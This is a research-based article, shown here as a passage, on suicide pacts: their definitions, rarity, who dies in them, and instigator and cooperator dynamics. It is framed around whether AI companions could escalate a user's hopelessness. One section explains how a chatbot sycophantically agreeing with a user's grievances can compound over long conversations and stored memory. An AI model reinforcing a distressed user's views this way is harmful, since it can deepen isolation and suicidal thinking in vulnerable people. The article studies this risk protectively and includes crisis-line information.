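# Suicide Pacts and AI Companions: What Research on Human Pairs Says About Escalation with Chatbots

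## What are suicide pacts and AI companions?

A suicide pact is an agreement between two or more people to die by suicide together or at about the same time. Most pacts involve two people who already know each other well, often a married couple. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Physicians have written about pacts since the early 1960s, while AI companions became common only in the 2020s. The comparison rests on a suspicion that a long, private exchange with a chatbot could feed a person's hopelessness in some of the ways a closed human relationship can.

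Suicide is preventable, and far more people live through suicidal thoughts than die by suicide. *Background and Rationale* (Ballesteros, Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues, 2024), the opening part of a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that 12.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2021 and about 48,000 people died by suicide. Anyone in distress, or worried about someone else, can call or text 988 in the United States to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. People elsewhere can contact a local crisis line, a doctor or the emergency services.

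### Consent, and what it separates

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a suicide pact, according to the case series *Exploring Suicide Pacts in the UAE*. Some definitions require the deaths to occur in the same place, some require them to occur at the same time, and some allow them to occur in sequence, but all require consent. *Suicide Pact*, a short literature review by Naviaux, Ur Rahim and Janne (2024), treats mutual consent as the essential feature and adds that everyone involved must intend to die, have the capacity to decide, and agree without coercion.

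Both people in a pact may consent even if only one of them had the idea. According to *An attempted "suicide pact" in Covid-19 era*, the dominant partner induces the act in most pacts. Psychiatrists call the partner who proposes a pact the instigator and the partner who goes along with it the cooperator. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a definition that rules out coercion, because a person can agree after months of pressure, and an investigator who arrives afterwards may find evidence only of the agreement.

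In a homicide-suicide, one person kills another without consent and then dies by suicide. A pact differs in that everyone consents, but this can be hard to establish from a coroner's file, because in some pacts one member kills the other with that person's permission and then dies. Kim, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Types of suicide pacts*, found 52 such cases among 277 American pacts. They note that an investigator needs some objective evidence, such as a written message and a motive, before calling such deaths a pact. English law makes the same distinction in the *Homicide Act 1957*, which defines a pact as a common agreement whose object is the death of everyone in it, "whether or not each is to take his own life".

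Ashley, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A comparative analysis of solitary suicides, suicides following homicide, and suicide pacts*, found that relationship problems preceded 81 percent of suicides that followed a homicide and 12 percent of suicides in pacts. Some of that gap may come from how the deaths were classified, because a coder who looks for signs of agreement is less likely to identify a pact between two people who were fighting.

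Unlike a pact, a suicide cluster involves no agreement. Ballesteros and colleagues define it as a group of suicides or attempts that fall closer together in time, space or both than a community would normally expect. A point cluster occurs in one location, such as a school, and a mass cluster spreads over a wide area within a short period. One proposed mechanism is contagion, in which exposure to one person's suicidal behavior influences others, who may never have met that person. But counts alone can make a pact look like a cluster. *Space–time self-harm and suicide clusters in two cities in Taiwan* reports three pacts found during a statistical search for clusters. One apparent cluster consisted of a couple and an unrelated person who died the next day. When the researchers counted the couple as a single event, the evidence for a cluster disappeared.

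When one person encourages another's suicide, only one life is at stake. In England and Wales, the *Suicide Act 1961* makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Assisted Suicide*, the person must also have intended to encourage or assist. The offence doesn't require an agreement between the two people, and the one who encourages need not want to die. Because a chatbot has no life to lose, encouragement is an obvious alternative to a pact as a description of its role.

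### How rare pacts are, and how anyone knows

In most Western data, pacts account for about 1 percent of suicides or less. Brown and Barraclough (1997), in *Epidemiology of suicide pacts in England and Wales, 1988-92*, counted 124 people in 62 pacts among 19,721 suicides. That is 0.6 percent of suicides, and about one pact a month. The rate had fallen by 27 percent since the 1950s. The share is even lower in American records. Ashley and colleagues counted 450 people who died in pacts, compared with 262,679 solitary suicides and 4,352 suicides after a homicide, so pacts made up roughly one suicide in 600. Including pacts in which one member killed the other raises the share only to about 0.2 percent. It is unclear whether pacts are rarer in the United States or just harder to recognize in American files.

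Some published estimates are higher, at up to 4 percent, and Naviaux and colleagues repeat a claim that pacts might account for a third of suicides in South Korea. They take that number from an earlier paper about Twitter posts, and elsewhere they apply it only to internet pacts. It is so much higher than every other count that it needs checking at the source before anyone relies on it.

Death certificates have no field for suicide pacts, so researchers have to infer them from other evidence. Brown and Barraclough searched the national register of deaths for people who had died by suicide within three days of each other in the same registration subdistrict. They found 160 possible pairs and six possible groups of three, then used death certificates to narrow the list to 72 pairs who shared a surname, an address or a place of death. After reading the coroners' inquest records for all 72, they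 excluded 10 pairs who had no connection, leaving 62. This method misses pacts that one or both people survived, as well as pacts whose members died in different subdistricts or more than three days apart.

The American studies rely on the National Violent Death Reporting System, a database that combines death certificates with reports from coroners, medical examiners and police. Seven states contributed in 2003 and 44 by 2019. Ashley and colleagues took incidents that the database already labeled as multiple suicides, and they read the written narratives of other multiple deaths for explicit statements or strong evidence of an agreement. They kept only cases on which the team reached consensus. For every circumstance in a person's life that the database records, "no" and "unknown" share a single code, so depression or isolation may be missing from a file only because no one asked about it.

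Registers and coroners' files outline people's lives but record very little of what the two people said to each other. Researchers depend on the few survivors for that. Rosenbaum (1983), in *Crime and punishment*, interviewed four survivors, added two cases from earlier literature, and compared these six cases with 54 clinical sketches of murder-suicide. In the pacts with survivors, the instigator had died. Much of what psychiatrists believe about instigators and cooperators is based on samples of this size.

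Brown and Barraclough observe that studies of survivors claim to find coercion in every pact, but they argue that partners who were reluctant to die are more likely to survive. Interviews with survivors will therefore tend to overstate how often one partner pressed the other. Files on completed pacts may understate it, because both possible witnesses are dead.

### AI companions and the people who use them

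Some companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell companionship outright, offering characters with names and personalities that a user can talk to for months. But many people form the same kind of attachment to a general assistant that they first opened for homework or email. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) describes a survey in which 27 percent of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9 percent of adult internet users, regarded the chatbot as a friend.

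The shares are higher among younger people. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68 percent had asked an AI system for advice and 33 percent had used one as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In a separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, more than a third of respondents had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

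These numbers measure how common companion use is, but they are a poor guide to how involved users are. "Used as a companion" can mean an idle chat or a year of nightly conversation, and only the second resembles the relationships in the literature on pacts. Users' ratings also vary by country. Almost half of Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

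The surveys also don't establish that AI companions isolate people. About 93 percent of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI use changes people's social lives, or something else explains both.

### How a chatbot carries a conversation forward

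A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word fragment is to come next. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Initial training on a very large body of writing sets the probabilities. Further training shifts them toward replies that human raters or automated graders prefer. This second stage is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

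An ordinary conversation does not alter the model. What gives a companion its continuity is text that the service puts together afresh for every reply. The text usually starts with standing instructions, which include the persona: a name, a manner, perhaps a backstory. Next may come stored memory, meaning short notes about the user saved from earlier sessions or passages retrieved from them. The conversation so far follows, with the user's newest message at the end. Write *s* for the instructions, *m* for the memory, *u* for the user's messages and *r* for the replies. The fortieth reply is then a draw from the distribution

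P( *r*₄₀ | *s*, *m*, *u*₁, *r*₁, *u*₂, *r*₂, …, *u*₃₉, *r*₃₉, *u*₄₀ )

Everything to the right of the bar affects the result, including the chatbot's own thirty-nine earlier replies, so long conversations can drift. Suppose a user complains that a sister never listens, and the chatbot sympathizes and agrees that the sister sounds cold. The model computes its next reply from text that now includes this agreement, so that reply will tend to treat the sister's coldness as a fact. The user also reads the agreement and may write the next message with more conviction. After forty exchanges, the conversation contains a long, consistent case against the sister, most of it built on the first complaint, and the standing instructions make up only a small fraction of the text.

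A chatbot's memory can carry the drift into the next day. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so services often drop or summarize older messages, and summaries tend to lose qualifications. The chatbot may then treat a saved note such as "sister is unsupportive" as plain fact in the next session. It has only these notes to go on, whereas a human friend would have slept and might be in a different mood or have met the sister.

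Drift can take a conversation in any direction, including toward calm or practical advice. Developers train models to resist it, and a new session without stored memory carries nothing over from earlier conversations. Drift is dangerous when it becomes escalation, in which hopelessness, commitment or planning increases over successive exchanges as each side builds on what the other says. The mechanism makes escalation possible but does not show how often it happens.

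### Four proposed risk factors

Writers on suicide pacts often describe four features of the pairs. The first is isolation, meaning that the two people have few ties to anyone else. The second is a dominant partner, the instigator, who proposes the pact and persuades the other, the cooperator, to join. The third is a closed dyad, in which the two people rely on each other and let no outside view in. A closed dyad need not be isolated, since a couple can have jobs, neighbors and weekly visitors and still discuss what matters only with each other. The fourth is romantic framing, the presentation of death as an act of love, loyalty or reunion. This framing can occur between siblings, and it can be absent between lovers.

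Naviaux and colleagues bring most of this together when they describe a typical pair as two withdrawn people in a tight relationship who feel trapped in a situation they cannot improve. The description is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Their review is four pages long and cites Wikipedia alongside journal articles, and much of the research behind it consists of case reports. Very many couples are also private and devoted, with one partner who usually leads, and almost none of them come close to a pact. A feature found in most pacts may be nearly as common among couples who live to old age, in which case it describes the pairs who died but does not help identify pairs at risk.

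Researchers therefore need to test whether each of the four features raises the risk for human pairs. They also need to test whether these features arise between a person and a chatbot that is always available, remembers what the person confided and has no other friends who could get involved.

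## Who dies in suicide pacts, and what do the records show?

Most people who die in suicide pacts are older and married, and many are ill. Researchers found this profile in England and Wales in the 1950s and again around 1990, and American records from 2003 to 2019 show it too. It is better documented than any of the four proposed risk factors. These people are very unlike the teenagers and young adults among whom AI companions are most popular.

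### Half a century of counts in England and Wales

The first national study, Cohen's *A study of suicide pacts* (1961), covered England and Wales from 1955 to 1958. Hemphill and Thornley's *Suicide Pacts* (1969) reports that Cohen found 58 fatal pacts in a period with 20,788 suicides, while other summaries of the study give 65 for the same years.

The two totals, 58 and 65 pacts, probably count different things. *Epidemiology of suicide pacts in England and Wales, 1988-92* includes only pairs in which both people received a suicide verdict, a restriction meant to match Cohen's. It gives a 1950s rate of 0.83 pact deaths a year per million people aged 15 and over, compared with 148 suicides per million, so pact deaths made up 0.56 percent of suicides. Fifty-eight pacts are 116 deaths, which is also 0.56 percent of the 20,788 suicides, while 65 pacts would give 0.63 percent. The smaller total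 therefore looks like the number of pacts in which a coroner ruled both deaths suicides. The other seven may be pacts that someone survived, or in which one member killed the other, but neither account explains them.

The reported rate also depends on whether a study counts pacts or people. Hemphill and Thornley express Cohen's result as one pact for every 360 suicides, or 0.28 percent, which is half the other figure only because each pact contains two deaths. They compare this with a London series of about 400 suicides that included four pacts, and conclude that pacts were four times as common in London. At the national rate, a series of that size would include about one pact, so the London excess is only three pacts.

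The 58 pacts Cohen studied involved 42 married couples, six other couples, eight pairs of close relatives and two pairs of friends. The average age of the people involved was 55. In 17 pacts both partners were seriously ill, according to Hemphill and Thornley, and most of the people had some disability, a category that included the effects of aging.

The 62 pacts from 1988 to 1992 look much like the earlier ones. Forty-eight were between husband and wife, and the mean age was 56. Equal numbers of men and women died in pacts, whereas men outnumbered women three to one among solitary suicides. Twenty-seven of the 48 marriages were childless, and nearly half of the people belonged to the top two occupational classes. The overall suicide rate had fallen by 35 percent since the 1950s, slightly more than the rate of pacts, so the share of suicides in pacts had barely changed.

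Only two of those 124 people lived alone, compared with about a quarter of people who die by suicide on their own. If isolation matters in pacts, it must usually be the isolation of a household from everyone outside it, which researchers can't measure by asking whether someone lived alone.

In *Partners in life and in death*, Brown and Barraclough (1999) re-examined the same 62 pacts using medical notes as well as coroners' records. They found mental disorder in half of the people and medical illness in a third. They judged the motive to be avoiding the loss of a partner through ill health in 26 pacts, euthanasia in nine and thwarted love in four. These motives are inferred from documents, and illness alone doesn't explain the pacts, because many couples live through serious illness without either partner becoming suicidal. Brown and Barraclough suggest that better management of illness might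 prevent some pacts, especially when an affectionate couple has few social ties and both partners are ill.

A later national survey, *Suicide pacts in the mentally ill* (Hunt, While and colleagues, 2009), identified 278 people who died in pacts between 1996 and 2005. That is about 28 deaths a year, close to the 25 a year in the earlier series. Seventy-seven of them (28 percent) had been in contact with mental health services in the previous 12 months. Of these patients, 68 percent had harmed themselves before, 29 percent died within three months of leaving psychiatric care, and 36 percent had missed their last appointment. They were also more likely than patients who died alone to have had a recent adverse event, typically a family problem. A missed appointment or recent discharge gives a clinic a reason to get in touch, so there were opportunities to intervene with some of these patients.

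### What the American registry adds

Two 2023 studies used the National Violent Death Reporting System, but they are not independent. Ashley and colleagues compared 450 pact deaths with solitary suicides. These are evidently the same 450 deaths that Kim and colleagues describe as 225 pacts without an assisted suicide, since the mean ages and percentages match to the decimal place. Kim and colleagues also included 52 pacts in which one member killed the other with permission.

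Ashley and colleagues compare the groups using odds ratios. Investigators thought a physical health problem had contributed to the death of 38.9 percent of people who died in pacts and 19.6 percent of people who died by solitary suicide. The odds are the share with the problem divided by the share without it, which gives 0.64 (0.389 / 0.611) for pact deaths and 0.24 for solitary suicides. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.15 to 3.17. The table below combines the main results from both studies.

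| | Solitary suicides | Pacts without an assisted suicide | Pacts with an assisted suicide | Suicides after a homicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 262,679 | 450 | 104 | 4,352 |
| Mean age | 46.3 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 46.3 |
| Physical health problem | 19.6% | 38.9% | 16.3% | 7.5% |
| Relationship problem | 32.1% | 12.0% | 22.1% | 80.7% |
| Mental health problem | 43.0% | 25.3% | not reported | 16.5% |
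| Any crisis in the previous two weeks | 25.9% | 21.3% | 31.7% | 65.8% |

The confidence intervals are somewhat too narrow. Ashley and colleagues treated the 450 people as separate observations, but they died in 225 pairs, and two people who share a home tend to share circumstances. In the worst case, both members of every pair have the same answer, and the study has only 225 independent observations. The interval for physical illness would then run from about 2.0 to 3.4, which still excludes chance as an explanation.

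Age may explain some of the difference in illness. People who died in pacts were on average nearly 11 years older than people who died alone, and older people have more physical illness however they die. Ashley and colleagues did not adjust for age.

*Factors associated with multiple‐death suicides among rural US decedents* (Soupene, Hays and colleagues, 2025) did adjust for age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and marital status. It compared 99 people who died in 50 linked incidents with more than 40,000 who died alone, all from rural counties. After adjustment, the two groups did not differ significantly in physical health problems, but with only 99 deaths in linked incidents, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Not all of its cases were pacts, because it included any suicides that the registry had linked. In one of its examples, a person found a partner dead and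 then decided to die, with no sign of a prior agreement. The study also draws on the same registry as the 2023 papers, for overlapping years. It weakens the case that physical illness distinguishes pacts from other suicides in the United States, but it doesn't settle the question.

Ages also vary widely around the average of 57. In American pacts they peak around 20, 60 and 80, and the youngest person was 14. Kim and colleagues note that earlier case series describe adolescent friends and couples whose pacts followed loneliness, trouble with parents or disapproval of the relationship. In the Asian studies summarized by Naviaux and colleagues, people in pacts are younger than in the West, whole families are often involved, and money problems feature more than illness. Pacts between strangers who meet online are another pattern. Western pacts typically involve illness in late life, but this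 does not fit every age group or region.

Among those tested, 13.6 percent of people who died in pacts were over the American drink-driving limit, compared with 26.2 percent of people who died alone. Ashley and colleagues take this as a sign that pacts are less impulsive and more planned, which would give others more time to step in.

It is less clear whether anyone outside the pact gets a warning. Ashley and colleagues found no significant difference between pacts and solitary suicides in how often people had told someone about suicidal thoughts in the previous month. Soupene and colleagues suggest that people in their linked incidents were less likely to disclose, but they don't report a significant difference on this measure. In most pacts the partner also died, so investigators can't ask what that person heard. This affects both comparisons, because in national figures for 2021 cited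 by Soupene and colleagues, about 39 percent of the suicide victims known to have disclosed their intent had told a current or former partner. Friends, relatives and doctors may have had as much warning as they do before other suicides, or less.

### Couples, and pacts that involve an assisted suicide

The registry has no field for how the members of a pact knew each other, so Kim and colleagues read the written narratives. They could establish the relationship in 249 of 277 pacts, and 203 of those (81.5 percent) were between romantic partners, including spouses. The rest were between relatives, friends or close acquaintances. Even if none of the 28 unclassified pacts were between romantic partners, the share would still be 73 percent. In the English series from around 1990, 55 of 62 pairs were spouses, cohabiting couples or lovers.

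The predominance of couples is weak evidence that romance is a risk factor. For most adults, a spouse or partner is the person they live with, share an income with and rely on when ill. If pacts develop through shared daily life, most would involve couples even if romantic love played no part. The counts also don't show how often people framed their pacts in romantic terms.

Pacts with an assisted suicide resembled other pacts in the members' ages, the balance of men and women, and the members' relationship to each other. Investigators recorded physical illness less than half as often in these pacts, but relationship problems and recent crises more often. The people in them were also more often Hispanic or non-white (20.2 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in other pacts).

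On relationship problems and crises, pacts with an assisted suicide fall clearly between other pacts and suicides after a homicide. On the other measures, they fall between the two or close to one of them. The comparison is rough because the homicide column covers only the person who killed, while the pact columns cover both members. Some couples may agree to die amid conflict and crisis, which would give their pacts something in common with homicide-suicides. Alternatively, some of the 52 cases may be homicides in which an investigator accepted weak evidence of consent. Kim and colleagues recommend a direct comparison with homicide-suicide. Until someone makes that comparison, the 225 pacts without an assisted suicide are the safer basis for conclusions about people who agreed to die.

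### Why the studies disagree about mental illness

Hemphill and Thornley wrote in 1969 that mental illness was not a cause of the pacts they described. But *Nine Suicide Pacts: A Clinical Study of a Consecutive Series 1974–93* (Brown, King and Barraclough, 1995) found that 11 of 18 people appeared to have been mentally ill when they died, and that three others had a history of mental illness. The other studies fall between these positions.

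Much of the disagreement about how many people in suicide pacts had mental health problems seems to come from how much medical evidence the researchers had. *Exploring Suicide Pacts in the UAE* used police files on six elderly couples and found a recorded psychiatric history in one of the 12 people. Nobody had carried out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs someone's state of mind from records and interviews with people who knew them. American registry staff, working from investigators' reports, recorded a mental health problem for 25 percent of people in pacts. Brown and Barraclough, who had medical notes, found a disorder in half. The figure was 61 percent in the study of nine pacts, which used both medical and psychiatric records. These studies differ in country, period and definition, and the smallest ones are very uncertain, but the estimates rise with the quality of the medical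 evidence.

The Dubai series deserves the least weight. Its six couples had an average age of 78, full autopsies were rare, and stigma discourages people there from seeking psychiatric care. In one case the husband called the police to confess before killing his wife and himself, which makes her consent doubtful despite a written message. The series' comparison table also lists three men for every woman in Western European pacts, but the English data show equal numbers.

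Another part of the disagreement comes from who was counted. Hunt and colleagues report that 47 percent of the 77 people already in contact with mental health services had an affective disorder (a mood disorder such as depression). That is about 36 people, or 13 percent of all 278 pact deaths. Nobody knows how many of the other 201 had a disorder that no service had seen.

Counting people instead of pacts can also make mental illness look less relevant to pacts than it is. If 25.3 percent of 450 people had a recorded mental health problem, that is about 114 people. They could be both members of 57 pairs or one member of each of 114 pairs, so the share of American pacts with at least one affected member is between 25 and 51 percent. The difference matters because a pact could depend on one partner's depression even if the other was well, as the small studies of instigators suggest.

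The American data show recorded mental health problems in 25.3 percent of people who died in pacts, compared with 43.0 percent of those who died in solitary suicides. Soupene and colleagues also found a lower rate in pacts after adjustment, with an odds ratio of 0.50. But both results depend on what investigators wrote down, and "no" in the registry can mean "unknown". Mental health problems could be equally common in both groups and still produce these percentages if investigators recorded them, when present, only about 59 percent as often in pacts as in solitary suicides.

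A gap that large is possible. A surviving spouse can often tell an investigator about months of low mood, but in most pacts the spouse is dead too. An investigator who learns that an elderly couple had cancer and heart disease may also think this explains the deaths and never ask about depression. Mental illness is therefore probably common in pacts and under-recorded in the larger datasets, but it is uncertain whether it is less common than in solitary suicides.

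### What the registry cannot measure

Neither Ashley and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report any measure of which partner was dominant or how closed the pair was to other people. The circumstances they analyze describe individuals, such as a person's illness or job loss. Closure is a property of the pair, and a file can be complete on both people without recording whether they ever discussed their plans with anyone else. Researchers have relied mainly on case studies to examine dominance and closure, including studies of the few survivors on whom the instigator and cooperator pattern is based and the handful of pairs from which Hemphill and Thornley derived the encapsulated unit.

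The low figure for relationship problems doesn't measure how much the couples depended on each other. A couple with no recorded conflict might have been content and sociable, or so dependent that neither dared to disagree. The "no" category also includes couples whose arguments no living person had witnessed.

The registry also contains only people who died by violence, so its odds ratios can't show how much a feature raises anyone's risk. Suppose a feature multiplies the risk of death in a pact by *R*ₚ and the risk of solitary suicide by *R*ₛ. Because both kinds of death are rare, the odds ratio between the two groups is approximately

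*R*ₚ / *R*ₛ

For mental health problems, Ashley and colleagues found a ratio of 0.45. If such problems multiplied the risk of solitary suicide by ten, they would multiply the risk of a pact by about 4.5. They would then be a serious risk factor for pacts, even though the table would show them as "less common in pacts". The same reasoning applies to relationship problems, with a ratio of 0.29. To estimate *R*ₚ, researchers would need a comparison group of living couples of similar age and health. The idea of using controls dates back at least to *A Controlled Study of Suicide Pacts* (Fishbain and colleagues, 1984), but the national studies have compared pacts only with other deaths.

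Some evidence about the pair as a unit comes from outside case reports. Soupene and colleagues read the narratives of the rural incidents in their study and identified "mutual dependency" as one of four themes, mostly among spouses and partners who had said or written that they could not manage without each other. The researchers did not report how many incidents showed this theme or look for it in the files of married people who died alone.

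*Epidemiology of suicide pacts in England and Wales, 1988-92* examined 62 pairs, and the coroners' files held enough detail to judge the strength of the relationship in 44 of them. Thirty-six relationships were stable, and eight involved arguments and earlier separations. Thirty-five of the 44 pairs were married, and 30 of those marriages were exceptionally close. By comparison, in an older study of solitary suicides, only two of 44 marriages had seemed stable. This is the best evidence that closeness is typical of pacts, although it comes from witnesses looking back after a double death, who may have remembered the couple as more devoted than they were. It also doesn't show that the couples were isolated from other people, because a devoted couple can have plenty of friends.

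The same files identify the husband as the dominant partner in eight of the 48 married couples and suggest that he may have led with his wife's cooperation. Witnesses recalled 15 couples talking about dying together, and both partners had signed a written message in 33 of the 62 pacts. The paper treats these facts as signs that coercion was absent, but a signature doesn't show who first proposed the pact.

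## How do two people come to agree to die together?

Case reports on survivors sometimes describe how one person raised the idea and why the other accepted it. Psychiatrists have drawn a sequence of five steps from such reports. Two people withdraw from others, and their relationship replaces the ties they have given up. Something then threatens to separate them. One partner proposes that they die together, and the other agrees. The sequence is based only on cases traced back from an attempt, because nobody has followed close pairs over time to see how many go through the early steps without attempting suicide.

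### The encapsulated unit

The first two steps come from Hemphill and Thornley, psychiatrists in Cape Town who were treating a teenage boy after a pact. They proposed that two people in unusual circumstances can form a social group of their own, which they called an encapsulated unit, that replaces the society around them. Most people also rely on a small circle of family and friends, but that circle is loose and changes as children grow up or jobs end. An encapsulated unit has "set hard", so its members can no longer bring other people in or join another group. Losing the partner would then mean losing all company. Hemphill and Thornley thought this prospect, more than grief or mental illness, drew such pairs toward suicide.

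Another person's presence normally protects someone who feels suicidal, but Hemphill and Thornley argued that in a pact, each partner strengthens the other's urge until the two act as one. This is an early description of escalation, but they inferred the process from its outcome because nobody had recorded what these pairs said to each other.

Hemphill and Thornley's cases fit the theory unevenly. The best fit is two women of about 60 who lived in a long-stay hospital, had kept to each other for years and feared the hospital would be broken up. The theory fits less well for a couple who killed their two children before they died. The father was about to start a job in another town and could not find a home there for his family. Hemphill and Thornley inferred that the couple could not bear even a short separation, but no one survived to confirm it. They also counted Hitler and Eva Braun as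 a classic pact, although Hitler had lost a war and expected a trial.

Hemphill and Thornley reported that an exclusive relationship was the only factor common to all their cases. But they chose the cases themselves and already knew how each relationship had ended when they judged it. They also thought that encapsulated units were probably fairly common and might dissolve on their own without strain. If that is right, most such pairs are never in danger of a pact.

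### What the case of the two boys can show

Hemphill and Thornley's most detailed case is that of P, a 17-year-old boy they were treating, and his friend R, who was 15. P's widowed mother objected to his having friends, made him do the housework and took most of his wages. He had given up the many friends he once had. R's father drank heavily and was violent toward the family. In less than a year the boys became very close, talked over their troubles at home and, in Hemphill and Thornley's view, built a substitute for family life. P's mother barred R from the house and kept trying to end the friendship. The boys discussed suicide for about a week and then attempted it together. Both survived.

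R's family included him again and discouraged contact with P, and his father's behavior apparently improved. R seemed to settle over the following months and, as far as the psychiatrists could tell, did not speak of suicide again. P returned to the same conflict with his mother. He told his doctors that he did not want to die and was trying to resist a constant urge, but he made at least six more attempts in four months despite psychotherapy, medication and other treatment. When Hemphill and Thornley wrote, P was back at work and attending daily psychotherapy, and a sister had come home from England to be with him.

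Regaining his family may not be why R recovered, because the boys differed in other ways. R was much less seriously harmed in the attempt, which may mean he was less committed to dying. P may also have led the pact, since Hemphill and Thornley describe R as rather submissive and P as eager to take on a father's responsibilities. If the partner who leads is usually the more suicidal, P would have been at higher risk whatever either family did. The follow-up also lasted only about six months.

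A single case can refute a claim that something always happens, though it can't show how often it happens or separate causes that occurred together. Hemphill and Thornley wrote that people who lose an encapsulated unit feel a continuous urge to kill themselves. But their paper also reports that R, who had lost the same unit as P, appeared to be doing well, which counts against this part of their theory.

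### The threat of dissolution

Rosen's *Suicide Pacts* (1981), a literature review, emphasized an exclusive and isolated relationship, a threat to dissolve it, and a powerful initiator. The threat is that illness, family, law or circumstance will separate the pair. The four factors that writers usually list leave this out, which is a serious omission because isolation, an exclusive relationship and a dominant partner can all last for decades. A threat arises at a particular time, so it could explain why two people who had lived quietly together for 20 years were in danger in a particular month.

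The threat tends to vary with age. In older couples, according to Naviaux and colleagues, it is typically an illness that will force one partner into institutional care, while in younger pairs it comes from pressures outside the relationship. Partners in both groups regard the loss as certain.

People who agree to die together because they see no way out are sometimes wrong. Hemphill and Thornley thought that the difficulty was probably temporary in some of their cases. They also retell a case from a study of 1,000 people who had survived suicide attempts in Britain before 1913. A young woman who supported her mother had lost her job, and the two were about to lose their room, which a few weeks' rent would have saved. The workhouse would have separated the young woman from her fiancé for a time. The couple spent a day looking for work, found none and attempted suicide together, but rescuers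 saved them both.

Brown and Barraclough named a specific threat to the couple, the loss of a partner through ill health, as the motive in about two in five English pacts. *An attempted "suicide pact" in Covid-19 era* states more broadly that mutual dependence can turn any adverse external event into a threat to the couple's unity. This is weaker evidence, because if any adverse event can count, no case could contradict the theory. Most couples go through illness, debt or family quarrels at some point, so researchers who look for a threat after the event will nearly always find one.

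A threat can also come from inside the pair. The Covid-19 case report describes an Italian couple in their sixties who had been together for 20 years. Their restaurant closed for good after the pandemic lockdowns. Over the next few weeks the man became ashamed and hopeless, and he felt that friends and relatives had abandoned them. When he spoke of suicide, the woman told him it was madness, and they fought about it, but he kept returning to the idea. She grew more anxious about living without him and eventually agreed. Both survived the attempt.

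His suicidal thoughts, rather than the loss of the restaurant, threatened to separate this couple. The proposal therefore created the threat of separation, whereas usually the threat comes first. The case also shows unusually clearly how a person who objects can end up agreeing, since she finally agreed because she feared being left behind. Treating his suicidal thoughts as an emergency might have removed her reason to consent. He saw his family doctor two days before the attempt but mentioned only tension and anxiety.

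This couple were also less isolated than the man believed. Close relatives had lent them money for the business, and their neighbors helped as soon as the woman asked.

### Who proposes, and who agrees

The standard description of the two partners comes from *Crime and punishment*, Rosenbaum's small study of pacts with survivors. The instigator was more likely to be a man with depression and a history of suicidal behavior. The cooperator was more likely to be a woman with no psychiatric illness and no such history. Rosenbaum also found that instigators resembled people who commit murder-suicide, in that depression was the most common illness in both groups. Clinicians should therefore assess whether depressed patients are a danger to others as well as to themselves.

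This portrait comes from pacts in which the instigator died and the cooperator lived. Brown and Barraclough objected that reluctant partners are more likely to survive, which could greatly distort the portrait. Suppose, as an invented example, that 25 of every 100 pacts involve a reluctant partner, who survives in 30 percent of them, and that someone survives in 2 percent of the other 75. That makes 7.5 pacts with a reluctant survivor and 1.5 with a willing one. Researchers who interviewed all the survivors would find reluctance in 83 percent of the pacts they studied, although it was present in only 25 percent of all pacts.

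Survivors also have legal reasons to play down their part. Hemphill and Thornley warned in 1969 that a survivor could face a murder charge. In England, the *Homicide Act 1957* had already reduced the offense to manslaughter, which is still a serious crime. A survivor who tells a psychiatrist that the other person proposed the pact and insisted on it appears less responsible, and the dead partner can't dispute the account. Many survivors may well be telling the truth, but the evidence that the partner who died was the instigator comes mainly from them.

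Other kinds of evidence support only parts of this portrait. *Epidemiology of suicide pacts in England and Wales, 1988-92* found few husbands described as dominant in coroners' files, though coroners would often have had no way of knowing who led. Evidence that the cooperating partner is mentally healthy is also weak. Brown and colleagues identified 11 mentally ill people in nine pacts, so both partners must have been ill in at least two of them. Adding the three people with a past illness raises that minimum to five.

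The instigator is sometimes a woman. In the case from before 1913, the young woman persuaded her fiancé, whom the examining doctor found mentally normal. *Exploring Suicide Pacts in the UAE* includes a disabled wife who urged her husband to end both their lives. No one investigated the relationships of the couples in that series closely enough to rule out subtle coercion by either partner.

Cases where both partners survive are more informative because each can contradict the other's account. In the Italian case, the man raised the idea and the woman resisted, which matches Rosenbaum, but neither had attempted suicide before or had a psychiatric diagnosis. For *Attempted Suicide Pact by Married couple*, Risal (2016) interviewed a husband of 19 and a wife of 20 in Nepal, first separately and then together. They had married a year earlier after pressing their reluctant parents to consent. The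 evening before the attempt, the wife quarreled with her husband's sister over dinner, and his father shouted at her. The next day the husband suddenly proposed that they die together. The wife said she had never considered suicide before, but she was upset and agreed on the spot.

Here too the man proposed and the woman agreed, but their histories fit the pattern less well. According to the wife's mother, the wife had once threatened to end her life when her parents opposed the marriage, which is also hard to reconcile with the wife's own account. The early steps of the sequence are missing as well. The couple shared a flat with the husband's sister, went to college and saw his family on weekends. Risal judged the attempt impulsive, and the wife agreed only moments after the husband proposed it.

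The best-supported part of the standard picture is that one partner usually proposes the pact, because this pattern appears even in cases where both people survived to give their version. That partner's sex and mental health vary too much to predict which of the two it will be. Apparent agreement may also conceal abuse. A violent partner may pressure the other into a pact, or describe a killing as a pact afterward.

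### Folie à deux

Some pairs share a delusion as well as hopelessness. Folie à deux is the older psychiatric name for a delusion shared by two close people. In the classical form, one person develops the delusion as part of a psychotic illness, and the other, who is usually dependent and isolated from others, comes to believe it too. The second person has nobody else to check the belief with, and by agreeing makes the first person more certain. The traditional treatment is to separate the two, in the hope that the second person's belief will fade while doctors treat the first person's illness.

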